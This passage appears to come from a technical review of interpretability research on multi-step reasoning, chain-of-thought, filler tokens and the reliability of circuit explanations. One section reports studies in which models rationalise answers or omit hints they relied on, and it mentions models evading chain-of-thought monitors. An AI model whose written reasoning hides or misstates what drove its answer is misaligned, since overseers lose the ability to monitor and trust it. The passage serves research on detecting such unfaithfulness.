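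Guo and colleagues report that the large models learned to ignore the distracting chains after very little fine-tuning. They consider this strong evidence that these models, too, switch from the guessing mechanism to the sequential one. The behaviour is consistent with that explanation, but any model that could recognise end entities without following a chain would guess in the same way, whatever its mechanism. Swapping in another chain's bridge entity, as in the Texas and California experiment, would test the fine-tuned models more directly.

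### Reading a reasoning tree from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, look for similar structures in pretrained models. They represent the correct solution to a problem as a tree and try to recover the tree from attention. In their simplest task, a fine-tuned GPT-2 has to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. If k is 3, the leaves of the tree are the three smallest numbers and the root is the third smallest.

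Their probe uses only the attention from the last token, averaged over all the heads in a layer. It first predicts which inputs belong to the tree and then the height of each one. For both steps, it labels an example by comparing it with the most similar examples in its training data, which leaves it little capacity to solve the task by itself. The score for each step is

score = (F1 − F1 for an untrained model) / (1 − F1 for an untrained model)

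For the fine-tuned GPT-2, the scores were 77% to 94% for selecting inputs and 88% to 98% for heights. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 couldn't do the task, and the scores were at most 26% and 21%.

The table gives results for LLaMA 7B with four worked examples in the prompt. The ProofWriter task is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions.

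| Task | Selecting inputs | Heights | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 45% | 93% | 95% |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 9% | 80% | 86% |
| ARC, one level of reasoning | 97% | 62% | 56% |

With 24 statements, LLaMA was usually right even though the probe could barely identify the statements needed for the answer. On ARC, the probe identified the relevant statements almost perfectly, but the model got many of the answers wrong. So the probe's success at identifying the relevant statements is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. In the first case, averaging over heads may hide which statements LLaMA selects, or LLaMA may select them at earlier positions, which the probe doesn't use.

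The probe could identify relevant statements from the first two layers of LLaMA, while its scores for height kept rising until the middle layers. This is consistent with the model gathering evidence before combining it, but the ProofWriter trees have at most one level of inference, so they provide little evidence about longer chains.

Hou and colleagues tested for causation only in GPT-2. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of those most focused on particular positions had little effect. But any method of finding the third smallest number needs information about size, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 follows the tree. For LLaMA, they report a correlation of 0.71 between the height score and accuracy across samples of ProofWriter questions.

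### From memorising to combining facts

The procedure has to be different when the facts are in the model's weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this case using an eight-layer transformer and 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. A real-world equivalent would be combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to get the year Barack's wife was born.

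The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, but its two-step statements used only 95% of them, so the model learned the other 5% only in isolation. In one experiment, the data had 7.2 two-step statements for each fact in the 95%. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but it was right on at most 9.2% of new combinations of those facts. Accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many training steps. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking.

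The researchers traced the change with activation patching and the logit lens. After grokking, the layers up to layer 5 retrieved the bridge entity, Michelle in the example, at the position of the first relation. The later layers combined it with the second relation to retrieve the answer. At the start of grokking, the logit lens could already detect the bridge entity in layer 5, but the entity's effect on the answer was still weak.

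Wang and colleagues explain the change by the amount a model has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step statements, or 313,600 items, while combining facts requires at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less, and increasing it made grokking faster. More two-step statements per fact also helped. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so the long delay isn't inevitable.

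The model never learned to combine facts from the remaining 5%, even after two million training steps. It retrieves the second fact in its upper layers, but training leads it to store a fact there only if that fact occurs as the second step of some training statement. The lower layers contain the missing fact, but the model finds the bridge entity too late to look the fact up there.

Comparison doesn't have this problem. In a second task, the model learned the attributes of 1,000 entities and had to compare them, for example to determine which of two entities was younger. It retrieved both ages in parallel in the lower layers, each at its own entity's position, and compared them in the upper layers. Unlike in composition, neither lookup depended on the result of the other. The model needed only one copy of each fact, and it also succeeded with facts it had learned only in isolation.

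### Why separately learned facts don't combine

Wang and colleagues tested the isolated facts only when combined with each other, so their results don't show which step fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps separately, using four kinds of combination adapted from *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). The last column of the table is for a model that runs the same four layers twice instead of using eight different layers.

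| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Standard model | Repeated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| combined with others | combined with others | about 100% | 100% |
| in isolation | combined with others | over 80% | 97% |
| combined with others | in isolation | about 0% | 97% |
| in isolation | in isolation | about 0% | 84% |

In the standard model, success on two-step questions depends on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between layers. When the model learns "Michelle was born in 1964" by itself, its lower layers already produce 1964, so the upper layers only have to convert that result into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to start from Michelle and look up the year, but learning the isolated fact never trained them to do that.

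Two experiments suggest that the upper layers depend on the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) for two-step questions but don't depend on the original entity for single facts. A linear map from layer 5 reproduced the final vector almost perfectly for single facts, but it worked less well for two-step questions. Blocking attention to the earlier position in layers 6–8 hardly affected single facts but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero.

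One remedy was to train only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying each entity and relation as internal vectors. This substantially improved accuracy on the failing combinations without adding any two-step examples. The extra training took less than an hour, after 263 hours of standard training, but the method requires knowing which facts the upper layers lack.

Repeating layers is a more general solution, which Wang and colleagues had also found to work, though slowly. A fact stored in those layers is available in both passes, as long as the bridge entity enters the second pass in a suitable format. Training seems to produce this format. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vectors in layers 1 and 5 was 0.81 with repeated layers, compared with about zero in the standard model. On natural-language questions, the model with repeated layers reached 79% when only the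 second fact had been isolated and 66% when both had. The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain because an appendix gives about 60% instead of 84% for the last row of the table and 80% instead of 97% for the second.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that repeating a model's layers doesn't make new facts fully usable right away. After they fine-tuned a model with repeated layers on 2,000 new facts, it could immediately use a new fact as the first step of reasoning but not as the second, even when it had recovered the right bridge entity. It needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

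He and colleagues also question how much grokking contributes. When they added training examples that used each isolated fact in both positions, the model succeeded within 300,000 steps instead of about a million, and they again recovered the bridge entity from its middle layers with the logit lens. They conclude that grokking extends an existing route to more facts and doesn't create a new way of reasoning. But the logit lens can't establish their claim that the two models use identical routes. In another version, which added examples only for the second position, accuracy rose late in training without a recoverable bridge entity, so a late rise in accuracy is poor evidence by itself that a model has learned to reason through the bridge.

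This account could explain why pretrained models handle countries as bridge entities much better than years. Texts about other Japanese cities may have taught a model to get from Japan to the yen as a second step, even if its training data never mentions Tokyo and the yen together. Few texts require a similar second step from a year to that year's Nobel laureate. Nobody has tested this explanation, but Pan and colleagues describe work suggesting that ordinary text often contains too few combined facts to trigger grokking, and that adding synthetic ones can help.

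Back-patching, which copies a late activation into an earlier layer, repaired many two-step failures in LLaMA and Pythia models. It could also be used to compare those models with the small ones. In Zhang and colleagues' standard model, layers 5 and 1 have near-zero similarity, which suggests that the lower layers couldn't use the copied vector. If back-patching does fail there, the small model and the pretrained ones probably fail for partly different reasons.

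## Does written reasoning carry the computation that produces the answer?

When a model writes "the country is Japan" before it answers the question about Tokyo, it produces a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary text. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which such steps brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small gains or even losses elsewhere. These results don't show how the model uses the text. It may write a correct step without relying on it, or rely on something it never writes.

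### What a written step adds

If a model resolves Japan too late in a single pass, the layers that could use it have already run. Back-patching can repair this kind of failure. Writing the word "Japan" has a similar effect, because the token becomes part of the input and its embedding is available from the first layer onward. Each written token gives the model another full pass through its layers, with the updated text as input.

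A token carries little information, since it records only one choice from the vocabulary. But later positions can also read the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values computed at earlier positions. The cache can hold information that the text doesn't show, but it can't send a result from a late layer back to an early one, so it doesn't make the computation deeper.

### Parity, one bit at a time

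In *Iteration Head* (2024), Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues give an early account of how a model can use its own written steps. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on tasks that update a state repeatedly. In the parity task, the model determines whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. It starts from 0, adds one bit at a time modulo 2, and writes each new state.

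Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1, followed by an end-of-input marker at position 5. The model produces each state in four steps:

1. The first-layer head attends to the marker and copies its position.
2. The first MLP subtracts the marker's position from the current one and adds 1, which gives the position of the next bit.
3. The second-layer head attends to that bit.
4. The second MLP adds the bit to the previous state.

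| Current position | Token there | Position of the next bit | Next bit | State the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | marker (state 0) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last state is 1, so the number of ones is odd. Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. Here the previous state is already at the current position, and the second head fetches the next bit from the input, whereas Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to previously written results.

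Interventions support this account. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers forced both heads to follow the ideal attention pattern, and fell to near chance when they removed either head's focus. They also trained a model to copy bits and then fine-tuned only its second MLP on parity, which was enough for 100% accuracy. The heads therefore fetch the inputs, and the MLP determines which operation to apply to them.

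In this circuit, the text carries the computation, but the training data contained every intermediate state and so determined which steps the model wrote. Correct steps don't prove that a model uses this circuit, because a one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity steps by some other mechanism. On strings of up to 32 bits, models with small embeddings that answered directly did better than those that wrote steps.

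### Several sources for the same word

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, problems about invented creatures so that it couldn't answer from memory. One problem states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The model writes out the chain from Max to lempus to tumpus to bright.

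They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary to find the heads that write the next word of the solution. All of these heads were in the second half of the network. They then traced that word back to its sources and found that some heads took it from the steps already written, others from the original question, and others from worked examples earlier in the prompt. The written steps were a source mainly when the model had to infer something, such as that Max is a tumpus.

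This suggests that the text is only one of several parallel routes to the answer. But Dutta and colleagues traced the routes through attention and vocabulary projections, and deliberately didn't switch them off one by one because other heads might have taken over. The traces show where the word was available but not how much each route contributed. A direct test would change a written step without changing the question. Suppose a model has written "the country is Japan" and a researcher changes "Japan" to "Peru". If the model then named Peru's currency, the sol, that would show that it follows its text, while "the yen" would show that another route is stronger.

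### Which sentences change the outcome

Newer models trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed this reasoning sentence by sentence in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. They generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

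To measure the effect of a sentence S, they resampled the rest of the trace:

1. Keep the text up to and including S, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the text just before S and let the model finish it 100 times, each time beginning with a new sentence T.
3. Discard the completions in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers:

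importance(S) = KL(answers with T ‖ answers with S)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If 80% of the answers are right after S but only 30% after a different sentence, S gets a high score.

Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack ("Wait..."), were the most important. Calculations were less important, although they made up about a third of all sentences. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, gave the opposite result, with calculations changing the answer most.

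The results are compatible. A plan determines which calculation the model does, and that calculation produces the number. If someone deletes a calculation, the model may redo it a few sentences later, so a low score doesn't mean the calculation is unnecessary for the answer.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked toward the answer 20, which counts a leading zero. In sentence 13, it switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

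Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions for later tokens changed. Because the later text stays fixed, this measures direct dependence on the sentence, while resampling also captures effects through the sentences that follow. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial given how much the measures differ, but it is too weak to treat them as interchangeable. Blocking attention also puts the model in an unusual state.

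They also found "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that state plans, express uncertainty or check results. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. But a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives, so these heads are weaker evidence of a sentence's importance than resampling.

### Patching a model while it writes

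Ordinary patching is difficult here because two runs soon produce different texts, so their positions no longer line up. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having one model write while a second processes the same tokens.

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of thought. An empty thinking block in the prompt switches the long reasoning off. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with this block in place, which raised its accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 0.189 to 0.411. They suspected that much of this gain came from reactivating the long reasoning the model already had.

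From the original model, they computed eight directions Q in each layer that distinguish its activations with and without the empty block. While the trained model wrote, they replaced only the part of its activations h that lies along these directions:

h ← h + QQᵀ(h of the original model − h)

They also made the reverse exchange, from the trained model into the original one.

| Eight directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
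|---|---|---|
| Related to thinking | 75% | 50% |
| Largest general variation | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

The gain was 40 more correct responses out of 180 per condition, and patching removed 30 of those 40. Patching single attention heads also reproduced much of the shift in activations. Head 18.19 (counting from 1) reproduced 44% of it, and this head gives about a quarter of its attention to the empty block.

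These results are about how a model switches into longer reasoning, not how it uses a particular written step. Removing the thinking-related component shortened the average response from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, so the missing text may explain the lost accuracy. But the patch acts at every position and in almost every layer, so it may also disrupt the computation directly. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the unpatched original model the trained model's written reasoning and asking only for the final answer.

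Other 2026 studies adapt patching to written reasoning steps. Dura (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patches heads across a sequence of generated tokens, with activations from other questions and random activations as controls. Dura interprets the results as evidence for distributed groups of heads that support reasoning. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses path patching to measure how strongly one head depends on another in a deductive task. This method could link the head that reads a written step to the heads that use it.

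### Steps that stay in vectors

A latent chain of thought feeds a model's internal vectors back in as input instead of words, which adds depth without readable text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies one such method, CODI. The same model learns to solve problems both with written steps and with six vectors in their place, and training pushes its internal state just before the answer to match in both cases.

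Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model on the rule

new state = old state × next input + 1 (modulo 50)

With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the states are 3, 13 and 16, and the model has to answer 16. The logit lens detected the intermediate state, 13 in this example, at all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

Patching showed that decodable copies of this state differ in how much they affect the answer. The researchers corrupted the second input, then restored activations from the correct run one position at a time. Restoring the marker just before the six vectors could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80%, the second recovered up to about 70%, and later ones recovered nothing.

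However, when they blocked the answer's access to all of these positions except one, any one of the first four vectors preserved most of the accuracy. The model probably keeps several copies of the state, and restoring a late copy can't override the corrupted ones before it. The last input went directly to the answer position by a separate route.

With four or more updates, usually only the last one or two intermediate states were decodable. The arithmetic helps explain this, because multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives only five possible results (0, 10, 20, 30 or 40), so most of the information about the earlier states no longer matters. Multiplying by anything except zero modulo a prime number keeps all states distinct. In that harder setting, accuracy dropped and the intermediate states could mostly no longer be decoded. So even a model trained to imitate written steps doesn't reliably carry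 out each of them internally.

### Computation behind a row of dots

Some language models can answer more accurately after filler tokens, which are visible text that contains no reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, numbers in order or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weights model, from 54% to about 72%. On short systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Another model, Qwen 3 480B, improved on only one of the two kinds of task reported for it.

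A dot contains no intermediate result, so the cache can carry the computation but the words can't. The cache gives the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers to compute through in sequence. The logit lens readings fit this. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as in a model without filler, but were spread over the dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task.

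When the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6, the first number typically appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still decodable but the sum was not, so the error was in the addition rather than the recall.

To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the cache at the dots from one question to another with different facts but the same number to add. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the cache came from rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions, and it became the output in 13% of cases. For sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most decodable produced 93% of the full effect. The cache at the dots therefore influences the answer, but it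 usually doesn't determine it because the model has enough information elsewhere.

They also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 most prominent tokens from the filler and prompted another language model to infer what the first model had been computing. The best version of this method identified the values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions. The intermediate results in these tasks are all easy to name, such as a number or a city, so an intention or a vague preference would be harder to find.

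### Influence, reasons and completeness

Editing or resampling a chain of thought can show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it states the reasons for the answer or includes all the important ones.

In the parity model, the written states affect the answer and record the successive results from which the model computes it. The dots also affect the answer, but they state no reasons. Text can also be accurate without affecting the answer. Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of resampled traces gave the same answer. After that point, a model may still write correct calculations that no longer change the result.

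Brauer and colleagues summarise two studies of cases where a model's written reasoning misstates or omits the reasons for its answer. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models rationalised their answers to comparison questions after the fact, even without an artificial bias in the prompt. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one answer is wrong, and a tendency to answer "yes" would explain both answers better than the arguments do. The arguments may still influence the answers if the model writes them first.

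The other study is a developer's report from Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They inserted hints into prompts and checked whether reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it. Brauer and colleagues report that the rate of mention was often below 20%, but much higher in some settings. When a model leaves out a hint it relied on, every written calculation may be correct and may affect the answer, but the text omits what determined the result. Given the report's date, its rates may not apply to current models.

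Written reasoning may be more informative on harder problems. If a task needs more sequential steps than a model has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks where they need a chain of thought. But the text could encode intermediate results in a form that people misread, and it could still leave out whatever the model works out within a single pass.

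Completeness is the hardest of these properties to test, because no edit to the text can reveal what is missing from it. The activation transplants used for filler tokens suggest a test. Researchers could give the same written reasoning to two prompts, one with a hint and one without, and swap only the cached activations at the positions of that reasoning. If the answer to the prompt without the hint then changes to follow the hint, those positions carried information missing from the text.

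## How far can a circuit explanation be trusted?

A circuit explanation claims that a few components carry out a behaviour and that the rest of the model hardly matters. Wang and colleagues tested this claim in three ways on their GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let F(X) be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names (right minus wrong) when the components in X work normally and all others are mean-ablated. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of heads removed from both.

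- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference to F(C without K).

F(M) was 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which gives the often-cited score of 87%. With a suitable K, every head made a difference of at least 1% of F(M). The circuit did worse on completeness. Random choices of K produced small gaps, but a search for the worst K found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as F(M). Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head, because it came within 0.1 of the full model, but random choices of K easily showed that it was less complete than the 26-head circuit.

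### The score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same settings. They then varied the settings for the circuit above. Cutting connections between components, instead of replacing whole components, raised the median score well above 100% when they kept to the token positions the circuit specifies. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score. Sentences beginning "When John and Mary" scored higher than those beginning "When Mary and John", with John as the giver in both.

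A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%, but averaging the two ratios gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) likewise warns that dividing by a small gap between the normal and corrupted runs can inflate a score.

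Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when activations are substituted from another input, which preserves it. Three automated search methods had failed to recover the "true" circuit in an earlier study, but they recovered it perfectly once the search used the same kind of ablation as the definition of the true circuit.

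Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, gives similar reasons why causal scrubbing disagreed with the 87% score. Causal scrubbing substitutes activations from other inputs, which is more destructive here than substituting average activations, and it tests individual paths instead of whole heads. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

### Two heads, either of which is enough

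Suppose heads A and B can each carry "Japan" to the position where a model answers a question about Tokyo's currency. The score is 1 if the model answers "yen" and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares this arrangement with one where the model needs both heads and one where each head contributes half of a continuous score.

| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are required | Contributions add up |
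|---|---|---|---|
| None, working run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A from the working run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove A and B from the working run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the failing run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore A and B in the failing run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a model has two heads, A and B, and either is enough for the task, a circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. It fails the completeness test with K = {A}, because removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with a score of 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. The minimality test also needs the right K. In a circuit with both heads, A looks unnecessary until the researcher removes B, so the test for A needs K = {B}.

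*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. It points out that an automated search that removes one connection at a time will discard whichever branch of an OR gate it tests first, then keep the other because the model now depends on it. On the same network, one search can therefore return only A and another only B.

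Gradient estimates can miss both heads in a redundant pair. If the score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the heads' activations, and both activations are 1, a small change in either has no effect on the score, so both heads get an estimate of zero. This form of attribution patching's false-negative problem affects every redundant pair. Integrated gradients reduce the problem.

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose searching both by removing connections and by restoring them. They classify connections that matter only when removed as AND, those that matter only when restored as OR, and those that matter in both cases as ADDER. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and the AND gates joined heads with different functions, as expected. The two searches must return circuits of similar size, or ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

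### Self-repair

In real models, the remaining heads can change their behaviour after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over much of the copying. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

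McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one factual prompt, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the answer's logit, also lowered it less, but the compensation was only partial.

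Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the answer's logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several model families, especially in later layers. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head raised the answer's logit.

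Part of this repair involves no other head or MLP. A language model rescales its final vector before computing logits, and removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector usually makes that vector shorter. Dividing by the smaller length raises all the remaining contributions. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

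With an original logit of 15, a scale ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair can also occur when a later head was already opposing the removed one. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right name's logit and a later head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. This looks like a repair of 1, although no component has taken over the task. Both processes seem to occur in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying gradually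 stopped doing so.

Redundancy can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two heads in the tiny Pythia-14M model that attend to words that clarify the meaning of an ambiguous word. At training step 2,000, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing just one of them, head 3.2, did nearly as much damage as removing both. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning on the task with Mary and John increased the self-repair of one of the name-copying heads. A circuit found in a pretrained model therefore needs to be retested after the model is fine-tuned for ranking.

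### How many circuits does one task have?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

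They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To count as a match, neurons had to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This is the more troubling result, because both algorithms passed a causal test that should have distinguished between them.

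The counts are large partly because XOR has only four combinations of inputs and two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had far more. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should explain why.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP, which learns a set of connections that can perform the task with all others set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the task with Mary and John, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections (4.1% of the two sets combined), compared with about 46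 for two random sets of these sizes.

They also repeated the search with other methods, varying details such as the random starting point or the order in which the software tests heads. ACDC deletes connections one at a time, while Edge Pruning, like DiscoGP, evaluates them all together.

| Method and criterion | Average connections per circuit | Connections in every circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
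| ACDC, values from another prompt | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, match the model's whole output | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, predict the right name | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
| DiscoGP, 20 runs | 987 | 20 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP, 20 runs with the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 99.6% |

Differences between methods may partly reflect the number of runs, but comparisons within ACDC and within Edge Pruning are still informative. Nearly half of an average circuit recurs in every run when the criterion stays close to the model's normal activations or its full output. The share falls to between 11% and 14% when the criterion checks only for the right name or sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Much of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from using undemanding tests.

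### Does the model use all of them?

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid implementations of the task, and that several are active whenever the model runs normally. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because a set of connections that can do the task in isolation may not be what the full model relies on.

The two circuits that share 96 connections also don't behave like heads A and B in the table. Removing the first leaves 93% of the second in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. If the second circuit were an independent backup, the model should still perform well. Either the shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. Running the second circuit alone, without the shared connections, would show which explanation is right.

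An even smaller circuit may find the right name without using anything like the full model's method. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, chose the right name in 86.7% of cases. Head 10.7 is one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress copying. The circuit supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys, so the head can't select where to attend. It probably attends about equally to every word and lowers the logit of each name. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall more, which would explain the high accuracy.

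In the full model, removing any one of these three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three connections form a chain, so removing one already breaks it. The search could also find good circuits without any of the three connections if it handled the two name orders separately.

A more general reply to non-uniqueness, noted by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation can be useful if it predicts or controls behaviour, even if others do so equally well. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Descriptions at different levels can also both be right. "The model favours the name that occurs once" is compatible with a list of the attention heads involved, and a BM25-like formula can summarise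 MiniLM's scores without naming every component.

This reply works only when the descriptions imply the same results under intervention. If two circuits differ in which connections they imply the model needs, an experiment can show that at least one of them is wrong. Calling a circuit "the mechanism" is therefore justified only when the evidence has ruled out such alternatives. Weaker claims may need less evidence. Kisako and colleagues applied one search method to ten tasks in five language models and found that arithmetic circuits resembled each other across digits and number words but differed from circuits for grammar. That comparison can be informative even if none of the circuits is unique.

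### When a patch creates the mechanism

Patching only part of an activation can produce an effect that depends on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. The first, x, is 1 for Japan and −1 for Peru, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use y, and the model would output "yen" if y were 1, but y is always 0 on ordinary inputs.

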